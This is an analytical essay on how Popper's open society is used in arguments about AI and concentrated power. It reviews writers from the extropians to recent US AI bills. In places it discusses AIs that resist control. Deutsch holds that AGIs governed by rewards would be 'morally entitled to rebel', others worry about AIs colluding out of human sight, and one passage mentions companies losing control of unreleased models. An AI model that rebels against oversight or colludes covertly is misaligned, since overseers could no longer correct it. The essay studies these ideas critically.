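# Popper's open society in arguments about AI and concentrated power

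## What Popper argued in The Open Society and Its Enemies

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) called a society open if its members can criticise, correct and peacefully replace their institutions and rulers. He set out the idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a two-volume defence of liberal democracy against totalitarianism. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the idea to argue about who should hold power over the technology. Some take Popper's ideas to favour development without central direction, while others take them to favour democratic control of the companies that build AI. Still others think advanced AI needs the kind of central control Popper distrusted.

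Popper wrote the book in exile. He came from a Jewish family in Vienna. Before he took a lectureship in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1937, he had taught mathematics and physics at a secondary school and published one book, on the logic of science. Kierstead (2019), in *Karl Popper’s The Open Society and its Enemies, and its Enemies*, quotes Popper's account of deciding to write the book in March 1938, on the day he heard that Germany had invaded Austria. He worked on it into 1943, while his wife Hennie typed and retyped the drafts. Several publishers rejected the manuscript before Routledge accepted it. Popper later called the book his "war effort".

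Popper took the terms "closed" and "open" from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who introduced them in 1932, and changed their meaning. *Open Society Unresolved* (Royer and Matei, 2023) compares the two versions. The members of Bergson's closed society hold together and care nothing for the rest of humanity. His open society would rest on a love of all mankind, which a few mystics might inspire in others. Popper saw little value in the mysticism. For him, a closed society is one whose members treat their customs or rulers as beyond criticism, as a tribe treats a taboo. In an open society, people have learned to be "to some extent critical of taboos" and to decide for themselves after discussion. Real states can be open in this sense to varying degrees. Popper found the first example in Athens in the fifth century BC, and he also counted the Western democracies of his own day as open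 societies. He thought that openness puts people under psychological pressure, which he called the "strain of civilisation", because those who must answer for their own decisions often miss the security of the tribe.

Popper's main targets are Plato, in the first volume, and Hegel and Marx, in the second. He reads all three as historicists, who believe that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Plato held that all change is decay and designed a state, ruled by a class of philosophers, that would stop it. Hegel saw history as the gradual unfolding of reason, and Marx saw it as a succession of economic systems that would end in communism. William Gorton explains Popper's shortest reply, a logical one, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Human knowledge affects the course of events, and we cannot know today what we shall only discover tomorrow, so we cannot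 predict that course. Popper allowed that history shows trends, but a trend depends on conditions and can stop when they change. He also thought historicism did practical harm, since people who regard tyranny as inevitable have a reason to stop resisting it.

Classicists attacked Popper's portrait of Plato from the start, and Gorton accepts that they exposed errors in his scholarship. Bertrand Russell and Gilbert Ryle praised the book highly, although Ryle thought its shrill tone weakened its force. Most of what later writers take from the book does not depend on Popper's reading of Plato, because his arguments about reform and rulers rest on separate premises.

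### The argument for reform in small steps

In chapter 9 Popper contrasts two ways of deliberately changing a society. Utopian engineering means remaking the whole society according to a blueprint of the ideal state. Piecemeal engineering means reforming one institution at a time, so that mistakes stay small enough to notice and correct. A piecemeal reformer also needs blueprints, but only for single institutions such as unemployment insurance or arbitration courts.

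Popper's argument for the piecemeal method starts from the limits of our knowledge. According to critical rationalism, his general view of knowledge, people learn by proposing ideas and eliminating errors through criticism, and they never reach certainty. He thought our knowledge of society was especially poor. He wrote that the sociological knowledge needed for large-scale engineering "is simply non-existent", because it must come from experience and nobody has enough experience of rebuilding a society. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, points out that Popper moves in this passage from saying "we do not possess" this knowledge to saying "we cannot possess" it, although his reason supports only the first claim. Alexander still thinks the second claim is probably right, given what happened when Soviet planners tried to get the experience.

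If nobody knows in advance what a reform will do, then every reform is an experiment. Popper's examples are a new tax and a new form of insurance. People can learn from an experiment only if they can connect its effects to their causes. If a government changes only the way it funds schools and attendance then falls, the new funding rules are the likely cause, and the government can alter them. If it changes the schools, the land law, the currency and local government in the same year, a fall in attendance might come from any of the four, or from a combination of them, and nobody can tell which one to undo. The bigger the change, the more unexpected effects it has and the less anyone can learn from them. Popper thought that utopian planners would end up improvising, which he called "unplanned planning".

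In the last, political step of his argument, Popper says that rebuilding a society must cause "considerable inconvenience to many and for a considerable span of time". A planner who stopped for every objection would never finish, so a planner committed to the blueprint has to ignore complaints and needs enough power to override them. Some complaints will be unreasonable, but others will be accurate reports that the plan is doing harm, and a planner who silences the people making them loses the means of learning about that harm. The rebuilding would also outlast the leaders who began it, and their successors might prefer a different blueprint and undo the earlier work.

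Alexander gives an example of central planning when information about errors travels badly. Soviet planners judged success partly by how much raw material workers used, so workers made everything bigger, including sofas and chandeliers. The chandeliers became so heavy that they might tear out of their ceiling fixtures. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, attacked the measure in 1957. He proposed attaching prices to goods, but central planners would set them.

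Popper also argued that reformers should find and fight the greatest and most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good. People can establish fairly well that poverty or unemployment exists and that it hurts, but they have no agreed method for deciding what an ideal society would be like. He feared that people who cannot settle a dispute over ideals by argument will settle it by force. A programme against suffering is therefore more likely to win the free agreement of many people.

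How sharp is the line between the two kinds of engineering? Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that it is hard to draw by size alone. Popper says that we must reform institutions little by little "until we have more experience", which seems to permit larger reforms once the experience is there. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, a companion work, Popper answered that the difference lies in the reformer's attitude. The piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, and the utopian has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. This is a better criterion, but it is not an easy one to apply from outside. According to Gorton, Popper himself at first classed the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. (Alexander has a separate objection, that some problems are too intertwined for anyone to solve them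 singly.)

### Why "Who should rule?" is the wrong question

Popper's argument about rulers, in chapter 7, resembles his argument about plans. Plato asked who should rule and answered that the wise should. Later writers gave other answers: the general will, the master race, the industrial workers, the people. Popper thinks the question itself is harmful because it encourages us to look for someone good enough to trust with unchecked power. He proposes asking instead how we can design political institutions that keep bad or incompetent rulers from "doing too much damage".

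His reasons are partly practical, since rulers are often neither good nor wise and it is sensible to prepare for the worst ones while trying to get the best. But he also wanted an argument that would hold against someone more optimistic about rulers, and he found it in a family of paradoxes. Any theory of sovereignty, here one that gives some person or group the final and unchecked right to rule, can defeat itself. The wisest man, once in charge, may decide that the best man should rule instead, and the best man in his goodness may hand the decision to the majority. The majority may then vote for a tyrant, whom anyone who accepts the theory must also accept.

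Popper's notes to chapter 7 add two related paradoxes. The paradox of freedom is that unrestrained freedom leaves the bully free to enslave the meek, and so ends in very great restraint. The paradox of tolerance is that a society that tolerates even those who are out to destroy tolerance may lose it altogether. Popper says that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be most unwise as long as rational argument and public opinion can keep them in check. He claims a right to use force if their followers refuse to argue and answer "by the use of their fists or pistols". People often overlook these limits and quote the paradox of tolerance as a licence to silence intolerant opinions.

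Popper thinks all of these paradoxes go away if we stop asking for a sovereign and state what we want from a government. He wants one that protects its citizens as equals, tolerates everyone who is prepared to tolerate others, and remains accountable to the public. Majority voting, together with institutions that keep the public well informed, is the best way he knows to control such a government, though he adds that no way is infallible.

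This explains his unusual definition of democracy. Democracies are governments "of which we can get rid without bloodshed", for example through general elections. Tyrannies are governments that the ruled can remove only by a successful revolution, which in most cases means not at all. Popper does not define democracy as rule by the people because, in his view, only governments ever actually rule. His definition also requires social traditions that make it hard for those in power to destroy the institutions that could dismiss them. He does not claim that voters choose well. Removing a government peacefully is roughly like refuting a theory in science, since both let people drop a mistake before they know the right answer.

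### Economic power and the state

Popper was wary of rulers, but in chapter 17 of the second volume, "The Legal and the Social System", he uses the paradox of freedom to argue against a minimal state. Unlimited physical freedom lets the strong man bully the weak one, and unlimited economic freedom similarly lets the owner of a surplus of food make a starving man accept servitude "freely", without violence. Popper says that nobody can question the injustice and inhumanity of the unrestrained capitalism that Marx described. He proposes institutions, backed by state power, "for the protection of the economically weak from the economically strong". The principle that the state should not intervene in the economy therefore "has to be given up". Elsewhere he supported a guaranteed minimum income.

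Marx expected little from legal reform while one class owned the means of production, but Popper thought that a democratic state could bring economic power under control by ordinary legislation, one institution at a time. He considered political power more basic than economic power, and therefore at least as dangerous. He calls "the control of the controller" the fundamental problem of politics, and thinks that anyone who gives the state new powers to restrain the rich makes this problem larger. He states the difficulty as a paradox of state planning: if we plan too much, we give the state so much power that we lose our freedom, and planning ends with it.

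His answer is to choose carefully how the state intervenes. It can lay down a legal framework, such as a limit on working hours, that applies to everyone and that anyone can read in advance. Or it can empower officials to act as they think necessary, within certain limits, to pursue the current government's ends. Popper prefers the first wherever it will work. Citizens can foresee what a general rule requires of them, criticise it, and change it in the light of its results. Officials decide case by case, often out of public view, so their mistakes are harder to trace, and each grant of discretion adds to the power of the state. Gorton finds that Popper became warier of this second, direct kind of intervention in later editions of the book. Popper did not rule it out, and chapter 17 gives no formula for how much is too much.

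Libertarians, conservatives and social democrats have all claimed Popper, and each can find passages to cite. People on different sides of the dispute over AI can do the same. The extropians, a movement of libertarian-leaning technological optimists, adopted his word "piecemeal" to describe voluntary, decentralised change. Those who want governments to regulate AI companies can cite his argument that the state should protect the economically weak. Popper feared state power but also wanted the state to protect people, and he thought that general rules and governments that can be removed made it possible to hold both positions.

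### Rulers whom nobody could remove

In chapter 7, Popper observes that no government has ever had unlimited power. So long as one man cannot gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else, "just so long must he depend upon his helpers". Soldiers may refuse to fire, and officials may refuse to carry out an order. Cornelissen notes that Popper considered this only an empirical point, not a real argument against unchecked sovereignty. It has become more important than Popper made it because it assumes that rulers need other people's help, and advanced AI might end that need.

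Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or institutions governs the future for a very long time and people can hardly change it.

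A ruler with AGI, and with machines for it to direct, might no longer need the soldiers, police and clerks whose cooperation every earlier ruler had to keep. Such a ruler could lose an election and stay in power, because nobody could enforce the result. Revolution, which Popper already thought hopeless against most tyrannies, would be harder still. If the ruler were also a singleton, no foreign power could step in, and a mistake in the ruler's values could become locked in. People disagree about how likely any of this is. But if it is possible at all, the institutions Popper asked for would have to be in place, and strong enough, before anyone acquired such power.

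## The open society as a voluntary, decentralised order

If no institution could restrain a ruler who controlled AGI, one remedy is never to create a central position that would give anyone such power. The extropians and several writers close to them draw on Popper to defend this view. They think that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, and that a central authority can neither collect it nor tolerate the dissent that would correct its mistakes. Max More wrote in *The Extropian Principles* (1996), a statement of the movement's beliefs, that an economy is too intricate for any body of experts to understand, let alone direct. He wanted people to try many arrangements at once, each with the consent of those taking part.

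### From "Spontaneous Order" to "Open Society"

More was president of the Extropy Institute. Extropians hoped to use science to lengthen life, raise intelligence and eventually move beyond the human condition. "Extropy" was More's word for a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve. In version 2.6 of the principles, from 1996, he called the political principle "Spontaneous Order", meaning order that nobody designs, such as the prices that result when many people buy and sell. He wrote that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. He also thought society was "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of distributed power coordinated by markets. His reading list for that version included neither Popper nor the economist Friedrich Hayek, although his argument about prices was close to Hayek's.

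More rewrote the principles in 1998. In September he asked the movement's mailing list to criticise a draft with seven principles instead of five, and said he wanted the style to feel "more sober" (More 1998, *Extropian Principles 3.0*). On 21 October, in a second post about version 3.0, he told the list he had replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", but did not say why.

Some of the change was only in wording. In 1996, More had written that progress needs the differing perspectives that "evolve in spontaneous orders". In the finished version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) kept the sentence but changed the phrase to "flourish in open societies". But he also dropped his praise of the free market and the line about evolving away from democracy, and he now allowed that extropians could pursue their goals in many types of open society. The new section says legislators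 should obey the same laws as everyone else, but it does not mention voting or democracy.

Popper's name appears only in the reading list of version 3.0, where More put *The Open Society and Its Enemies* under "Economics/Society", beside a book by Hayek. The list carries a note that a listing does not imply full agreement. None of the ten books More recommends reading first is by Popper. They include Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for a market society without a state. So More acknowledges a fairly small debt to Popper.

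### Where More follows Popper and where he departs from him

More is closest to Popper on criticism. He says that extropians "apply critical rationalism to society" by keeping every institution open to improvement, and that better ideas emerge when people propose many and select among them critically. Like Popper, he distrusts plans for a perfect society, and in place of utopia he offers "extropia", an open and evolving framework in which people form whatever institutions they prefer. More (2003) describes extropia as "ever-receding stretch goals for society" in version 3.11 of *Principles of Extropy*. Popper would have liked the refusal of a blueprint, but probably not the stretch goals. Popper wanted reformers to look for the worst existing evils because people can agree about those, whereas More wants them to keep reaching for something better.

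The larger difference is that More asks for consent. "Social engineering should be piecemeal", he writes, as people improve institutions one by one "on a voluntary basis". Popper's examples of piecemeal reform include a new tax and unemployment insurance, and both bind citizens who voted against them. Popper asks that those citizens be able to criticise the law and dismiss the government that passed it. More accepts even rigid, hierarchical communities within an open society "so long as individuals are free to leave".

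Popper's own reasoning about experiments provides a good argument for a voluntary, decentralised order. A reformer who changes one national law can only compare the country before and after. If ten communities run their schools in ten different ways, everyone can compare the results at the same time, and a bad idea hurts only the people who chose it, who can still move away. More calls this "social parallel processing". The comparison is imperfect because people who volunteer for an unusual school probably differ from those who don't, but a single national reform has problems too.

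The freedom to leave is a weaker protection than the power to dismiss rulers. People can leave only if they have somewhere to go and the means to get there. Popper's starving man, who accepts servitude "freely", has neither, and under a singleton there would be nowhere to go. Consent within a group also does not protect outsiders. If a group unanimously agrees to develop a dangerous technology, neighbours who never joined will bear part of the risk. More seems to have noticed a problem like this. In 1998 he wrote that coercion was unacceptable even for the supposed good of the whole, but in 2003 he condemned it only "outside the realm of self-protection". He does not say how far that exception extends, and it could cover a great deal of AI regulation, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

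### Criticism without a central editor

Other writers in the movement had already used Popper more directly. *The Open Society and Its Media*, an article in the journal *Extropy* by the programmer Mark Miller with Tribble and colleagues (1994), cites both *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and Popper's book on the logic of science. It starts from Popper's view that knowledge grows through criticism, and argues that a society's media matter because criticism can't add to knowledge if readers can't find it.

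Miller was helping to build Xanadu, an early hypertext system. On the web at the time, links ran only from the citing document to the cited one, so someone reading a mistaken claim could not see who had refuted it. Xanadu's links ran both ways and attached to a particular passage, and a critic could add one without the author's permission. Readers could filter links by the reputation of whoever endorsed them, and could see when nobody had answered an objection. Miller and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to run a server, "in order to make centralized control impossible".

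This is more faithful to Popper than More's use of him, because it adds a means of criticism without changing the form of government. Miller rejoined the project in 1988 largely because he feared nanotechnology, building things atom by atom, and thought no individual was clever enough to deal with its dangers.

### Many AIs in place of one

Around 2017 Miller took up the same problem for AI with Peterson and Duettmann, two colleagues from the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that studies emerging technologies. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, they oppose building one supremely powerful AGI and giving it the right goals. Citing Popper by name, they write that political philosophers asked "Who should rule?" for centuries, and that the subject advanced only when people questioned whether there must be a single ruler. In their view, designers of a perfectly benevolent AGI repeat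 the old mistake, except that they hope to build the perfect dictator instead of finding one.

Popper assumed that somebody would govern, whereas Peterson and colleagues are mainly interested in dividing power. They describe civilisation as an existing superintelligence with no single goal, made up of people, firms, states and machines that make requests of one another. When people deal with each other voluntarily, each expects to gain, so society tends to move, imperfectly, towards changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. Peterson and colleagues would add many AGIs to this arrangement, deployed at the same time by different parties for different ends, with none strong enough to dominate the rest. They argue that if engineers understand a new AGI well enough to give it good goals, they should also be able to stop it from seizing control and spread the technology instead.

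This works only if an AGI cannot break into everyone else's computers. The authors therefore want software that gives each program only the permissions it needs. Their best example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose security its developers have proved mathematically. A correct proof holds however clever the attacker is. The authors admit that the proof assumes the hardware behaves as described, and a manufacturer may have hidden a trap door in the chip. They expect few companies to adopt secure designs that cost even slightly more to run.

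To defend against physical weapons, they also propose what the engineer Eric Drexler called an "active shield", a network of automated monitors that watch for attacks and watch one another. No human would see what the monitors observed unless it met criteria that everyone had agreed beforehand. William Binney, then an official at the US National Security Agency, built something similar on a small scale. His system encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The programme was cancelled shortly before the attacks of September 2001, and a similar one without those protections eventually replaced it.

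The Binney case is evidence that the idea could work technically, but it also exposes a political weakness, because a government could drop the safeguards. The shield is also less decentralised than its name suggests. Peterson and colleagues say that, once deployed, it would maintain "an effective monopoly of force" and act physically against any monitor that broke the rules. That is close to a definition of a state. They rely on public designs and simultaneous deployment by all sides to prevent abuse, but citizens would still need some way to change the shield's rules if they turned out to be wrong, which Popper called the control of the controller.

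They model such controls on the United States Constitution. Its framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design an ideal government, and they accepted slowness and gridlock as a result. Popper took the same approach to rulers, though Peterson and colleagues cite James Madison here. The Constitution has a serious limit as evidence about AGI, because constitutions have restrained institutions staffed by people, who can refuse orders and who need one another's work. Peterson and colleagues concede that there is "less solid ground" for predicting how AGIs would behave.

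They also acknowledge that once AGI can do every job better, human skills may have little or no economic value, and people without capital would lose their bargaining power in voluntary exchange. Their remedy is Drexler's "Inheritance Day", a chosen date on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of it would be held in trust and released gradually so that people did not trade it away at once. How to define an equal share remains unsolved. They do at least recognise that a voluntary order depends on a prior distribution of property, which the market did not create.

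Duettmann, Miller and Peterson turned the paper into a book, *Gaming the Future*. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, repeats the point about "Who should rule?" without naming Popper. The authors add that a race towards a singleton is dangerous even if nobody can build one, because a nuclear-armed state that believes a rival is about to take over the world has a reason to strike first. A decentralised defence has a similar problem, since one side may be ready to deploy before the others and decide to attack while it can. In the earlier paper, the authors wrote of this problem, "We see no simple answer to this challenge."

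The chapter also concedes that the habit of voluntary dealing can break down if one entity grows so large that "the rest of the world is not much bigger". A player has reason to uphold common rules while it needs the others, but not once it could beat all of them together. The book therefore gives good reasons for keeping power divided, but fewer reasons to expect that it will stay divided if one developer gets far ahead. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, called the book "very optimistic" about AIs cooperating. The book itself raises the concern that AIs could make agreements that people cannot detect, or leave people out because AIs can bind themselves to promises more reliably. In *Gaming the Future* (2024), a summary of a revised edition, Duettmann still warns against "statist solutions" that concentrate the capacity for violence without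 checks and balances.

### Deutsch's case for treating an AGI as a person

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, draws a similar distrust of control from Popper's theory of knowledge. His 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* uses the phrase "open society" but cites Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations*, not *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945).

Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. He infers from Popper's account, in which people do this by guessing and criticising, that any thinking entity must work in fundamentally the same way. He concludes that a true AGI would be a person. A chess program improves as its designers confine it more narrowly to moves that lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn chess, but it could also refuse to play, or invent another game halfway through. Deutsch thinks governing such a mind by a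 stream of rewards and punishments would be oppression, like raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life. He thinks the victims would be "morally entitled to rebel", and that sooner or later some of them would.

On this view, safety comes from giving AGIs full "human" rights and the same membership of the culture as humans. Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some humans are, but thinks the law could deal with them. An AGI that copied itself would have to share its possessions with the copy, and courts could fine it. He also doesn't fear that AGIs would outthink us, because a human brain can in principle carry out any computation an AGI can, and technology can equalise differences in speed and memory. The claim about technology is the weak point, because whether it equalises these differences in time depends on who owns the hardware, and an argument about what brains can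 compute does not settle that.

Deutsch also calls the open society "the only stable kind of society". Yet earlier in the same essay he says that prehistoric cultures suppressed almost all innovation "for thousands of centuries", and no open society has lasted even a small fraction of that time. He could reply that he means a different kind of stability. A static culture may last while its surroundings stay the same, but it has trained its members out of the creativity they would need to meet a new danger. An open society changes constantly and can solve problems nobody foresaw.

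That reply makes the two statements consistent, but it does not remove the worry about value lock-in, because hundreds of thousands of years is long enough to matter. A world regime with no rivals and machines to handle practical surprises might last too. Deutsch himself says we do not know how to prevent a static culture from evolving among artificial minds. Popper was less confident than Deutsch here, as his paradox of tolerance and his remarks on the strain of civilisation show.

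### Can a trained system create new knowledge?

Deutsch's other premise is about how to build an AGI. He writes that defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped", because a thinker must be free to form and revise its own objectives. Developers have kept this approach, training language models to predict text and then rewarding them for doing well on tasks, many of which have answers that a computer can check.

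Systems built on such models have since found new mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs, a separate program scores their output, and the best ones go back to the model as starting points for further attempts. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible, in a grid three points wide in every dimension, without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve, which uses the general model Gemini in a similar way, found how to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

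These results refute the claim that training towards testable objectives cannot yield new knowledge. Nobody knew the results before, and there are far too many possible sets of points for anyone to try them all. AlphaEvolve also counts against Deutsch's picture of AI progress as an ever narrower search, since Gemini, the model it uses, can also write software and answer legal questions.

These results do not refute everything Deutsch says. People posed the problems and decided how to score the answers, whereas Deutsch's thinker decides for itself what is worth asking. He might add that a larger set of points is not an explanation, although FunSearch did return a short program that shows how to build the set. A discovery also does not show that the system that made it is a person. But if no achievement could ever count as evidence of creativity in a trained system, his claim can no longer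 be refuted, and a follower of Popper should be uncomfortable with that.

The distinction between solving problems and being a person matters more to the question of power than the definition of creativity does. Deutsch was hopeful partly because he thought a mind forced to think in only one way would be bad at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, which would put tyrants with enslaved AGIs at a disadvantage. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve give some reason to doubt this, because they suggest that a system may be able to solve very hard problems for its owner without having any wish to refuse. If so, granting rights to artificial persons would do little to restrain the people who own such systems.

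## The open society as democratic control of AI companies

Other readers of Popper focus on the owners of AI systems. They think a few technology companies already hold power that voters cannot take away, and that an open society must bring this power under laws the public controls. Popper makes a similar argument in his chapter on economic power, where he asks the state to protect the weak from the strong. But a regulator strong enough to restrain the world's largest companies would also be very powerful, and critics of regulation doubt that anyone could restrain the regulator.

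### Professionals who can question the machine

In *The Open Society and its AI*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2024) cites Popper directly. He begins with what the law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt", which builds up when people depend on software that nobody can fully explain. A large program is too complicated for one person to understand, so its makers divide it into parts and give each to a small team. Because each team knows only its own part, there may be no one who can explain why the program as a whole goes wrong.

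Lawrence's example is Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Horizon recorded shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches for theft or false accounting. Lawrence says that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu could control the system they had deployed. He thinks that if the software had been open source, outside experts could have read it, and Fujitsu would never have got away with calling Horizon robust.

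In Lawrence's account, a society normally deals with such problems through its professions. Lawyers, accountants and civil administrators are Popper's "piecemeal social engineers", who find what is going wrong and fix it. They used to work with letters and ledgers, which they understood. Computers have replaced these, and the people who understand computers mostly work for technology companies, so the ability to find mistakes has moved out of public institutions. Lawrence calls this danger "information totalitarianism". He says the latest case is OpenAI's hope of solving society's problems with a general intelligence that the company would develop, deploy and control.

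Lawrence proposes open development and better-equipped professionals. A civil administrator should be able to ask a system how it is working and get a useful answer. He admits that rebuilding the software is a huge task, but hopes that language models that write code will make it feasible. Those models might also add to the debt if they produce software faster than professionals can read it.

This is a loose reading of Popper, who used "piecemeal engineering" to mean a method of reform and did not assign it to particular professions. He was also wary of giving officials much discretion. But Lawrence has noticed that Popper's argument depends on somebody being able to detect mistakes, so that reformers can learn from them. In a society run on software, that takes technical skill and access.

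Horizon supports his argument less well than he suggests. The Post Office belonged to the state, its own lawyers brought many of the prosecutions, and the courts presumed that the computer was working properly. The professions were involved, but they failed. The correction came from branch managers who compared their experiences, journalists who listened to them, and a civil case that the managers won in 2019. Open code would have helped the defendants, as would a rule that anyone who relies on a computer's records in court must first show that they are reliable. Such a rule is a good example of piecemeal reform.

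### Concentrated data and divided government

In *The Open Future and its Enemies*, whose title adapts Popper's, Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026) credit Popper with the view that the most important feature of democracy is the bloodless transfer of power. They think today's autocrats want AI because it could help them prevent such a transfer. The three are a journalist, a computer scientist and a lawyer. The lawyer, Paul Nemitz, was responsible at the European Commission for introducing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

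The book describes a conflict between how democracies and technology companies organise power. Democracies divide it among institutions that check one another, and they give each person rights that no calculation can override. Technology companies gather data about everyone in one place. A company uses this data to build a profile of each person and predict what they will do. It can then adjust what they see to change what they do, so it has no need to overrule them. Pfeffer and colleagues argue that this could lead to dictatorship without any superhuman AI, requiring only "an alliance of super-rich companies with super-powerful states".

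It is unclear how far anyone can use a profile to steer a voter, and changing a political opinion is much harder than predicting a purchase. There is firmer evidence that people and governments depend on a few companies. ChatGPT had over 80 per cent of the consumer chatbot market in 2025. Germany's federal government paid Microsoft 204.5 million euros for licences in 2024, while its budget for "digital sovereignty and sovereign tech" was 28.7 million. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, after he signed an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. He lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and he can no longer pay with Visa, Mastercard or American Express. Private companies carried out the government's order. Popper thought that rulers depend on their helpers, and a ruler whose helpers are a few dominant companies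 has fewer people to persuade.

The "open future" of the title means that the future is not fixed, which Pfeffer and colleagues attribute to chance in nature and people's ability to begin something new. They argue that a system trained on past data can only calculate how the past is likely to continue. If governments hand their decisions to such a system, they get a false sense of security and their citizens get out of the habit of judging for themselves. Popper had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in his logical reply to historicism. Invoking quantum physics, as the book does, adds little, since chance among particles does not prevent anyone from forecasting next year's school enrolment. Pfeffer and colleagues also claim that AI will be unable to innovate for the foreseeable future, which the discoveries of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve refute.

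Pfeffer and colleagues' better point is that a prediction can cause the event it predicts. Suppose a bank's software predicts that businesses in one district will fail, and the bank refuses them loans. Some then fail for lack of money, and next year's data seem to confirm the prediction. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". Pfeffer and colleagues demand a right to have a human being make and explain any important decision, which would give the refused businesses a way to challenge the prediction.

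Their later chapters contain many proposals, some of them for individuals, such as changing one's messaging app. The main ones for governments concern market entry, competition and enforcement. Independent testers should check AI before it goes on sale, as they already check new cars, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets most makers certify their own products. Competition authorities should be able to act before a company dominates its market, without waiting for it to abuse its position. The law should also require different companies' systems to work together. The book's example is Nvidia, whose CUDA software works properly only with Nvidia's own chips, so that customers who have written programs for it have to keep buying them. For enforcement, the authors want public authorities, affected citizens and civil-society groups all to be able to bring cases, because an authority may be too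 timid or too short of staff to do so. (They would also never grant legal personhood to an AI, which puts them directly at odds with Deutsch.)

Most of this fits Popper well. Citizens who can sue do not have to wait for an official to agree that something is wrong. Pfeffer and colleagues' idea of a good law fits less well. They say the best laws stay in force for decades or even centuries, and that regulators should not wait for evidence of harm before they legislate. Popper wanted reformers to expect mistakes and keep revising. Pfeffer and colleagues could answer that they want broad principles, which courts reinterpret as technology changes, but broad principles also give more discretion to whoever applies them.

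For enforcement, the book proposes putting competition, consumer protection, data protection and the control of AI under a single independent authority. Companies now deal with many regulators, each of which sees only part of what a company does. The proposed model is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which combines several of these tasks and has fined Facebook several billion dollars. But the book also notes that the Trump administration has set out to restrict the FTC's independence. A government that did the same to the merged authority would gain influence over four fields at once. The book calls for the law to guarantee the authority's independence, but American law had protected the FTC's commissioners too. The book also suggests letting separate authorities share what they find in their investigations, which would bring much of the benefit with less of the danger.

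### Does licensing disperse power or concentrate it?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, thinks that some regulation would produce the concentration of power it is meant to prevent. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) appeals to the Enlightenment's trust in ordinary people and does not cite Popper. It responds to a white paper on "frontier" models, the most capable ones, which proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developing them. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

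Howard argues that because these models are general-purpose tools, nobody can guarantee that they will never do harm, just as nobody can make a pen that cannot write a blackmail letter. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service. But people inside the company still have the full model and can study it, retrain it and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a strong reason to steal the model, get a job that gives access to it, or spend the roughly 100 million dollars that training one cost at the time. Licensing makes matters worse, because newcomers need permission before they can try to catch up. An "undemocratic licensing board" would grant that permission, and Howard thinks it could become the most powerful group in the world.

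He would still regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, make people liable for the harm they do, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. He would leave the development of models alone because, he argues, a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. Development and use were easier to separate in 2023. Developers now let models run programs and act on computers during training and testing, so use begins well before release. By September 2026, companies had lost control of models that they had not yet released.

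Howard's advice not to hurry rests on the premise "We have time", which he supports with a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at under 1 per cent. We still don't know when transformative AGI will arrive, but a figure that low is no longer believable. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Some members of Congress want a power to limit how far AI may take over AI research. Howard wrote in the same essay that no data allowed definitive predictions about how far AI could go. Without the forecast he loses his case for waiting, but his worry about concentrated power does not depend on it, and faster progress makes that worry more pressing.

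Those who want regulation reply that an unregulated company is not accountable to the public either. Howard himself says that Google gets ahead because it has more data, makes its own chips and uses its AI to improve its AI. None of that requires a licence, so leaving such companies alone would not disperse their power. Senator Adam Schiff of California makes the political version of this reply, without mentioning Popper, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He says that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves over social media and that this failed.

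In December 2026 Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the act with two other proposals in Congress. None of the three is law yet. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

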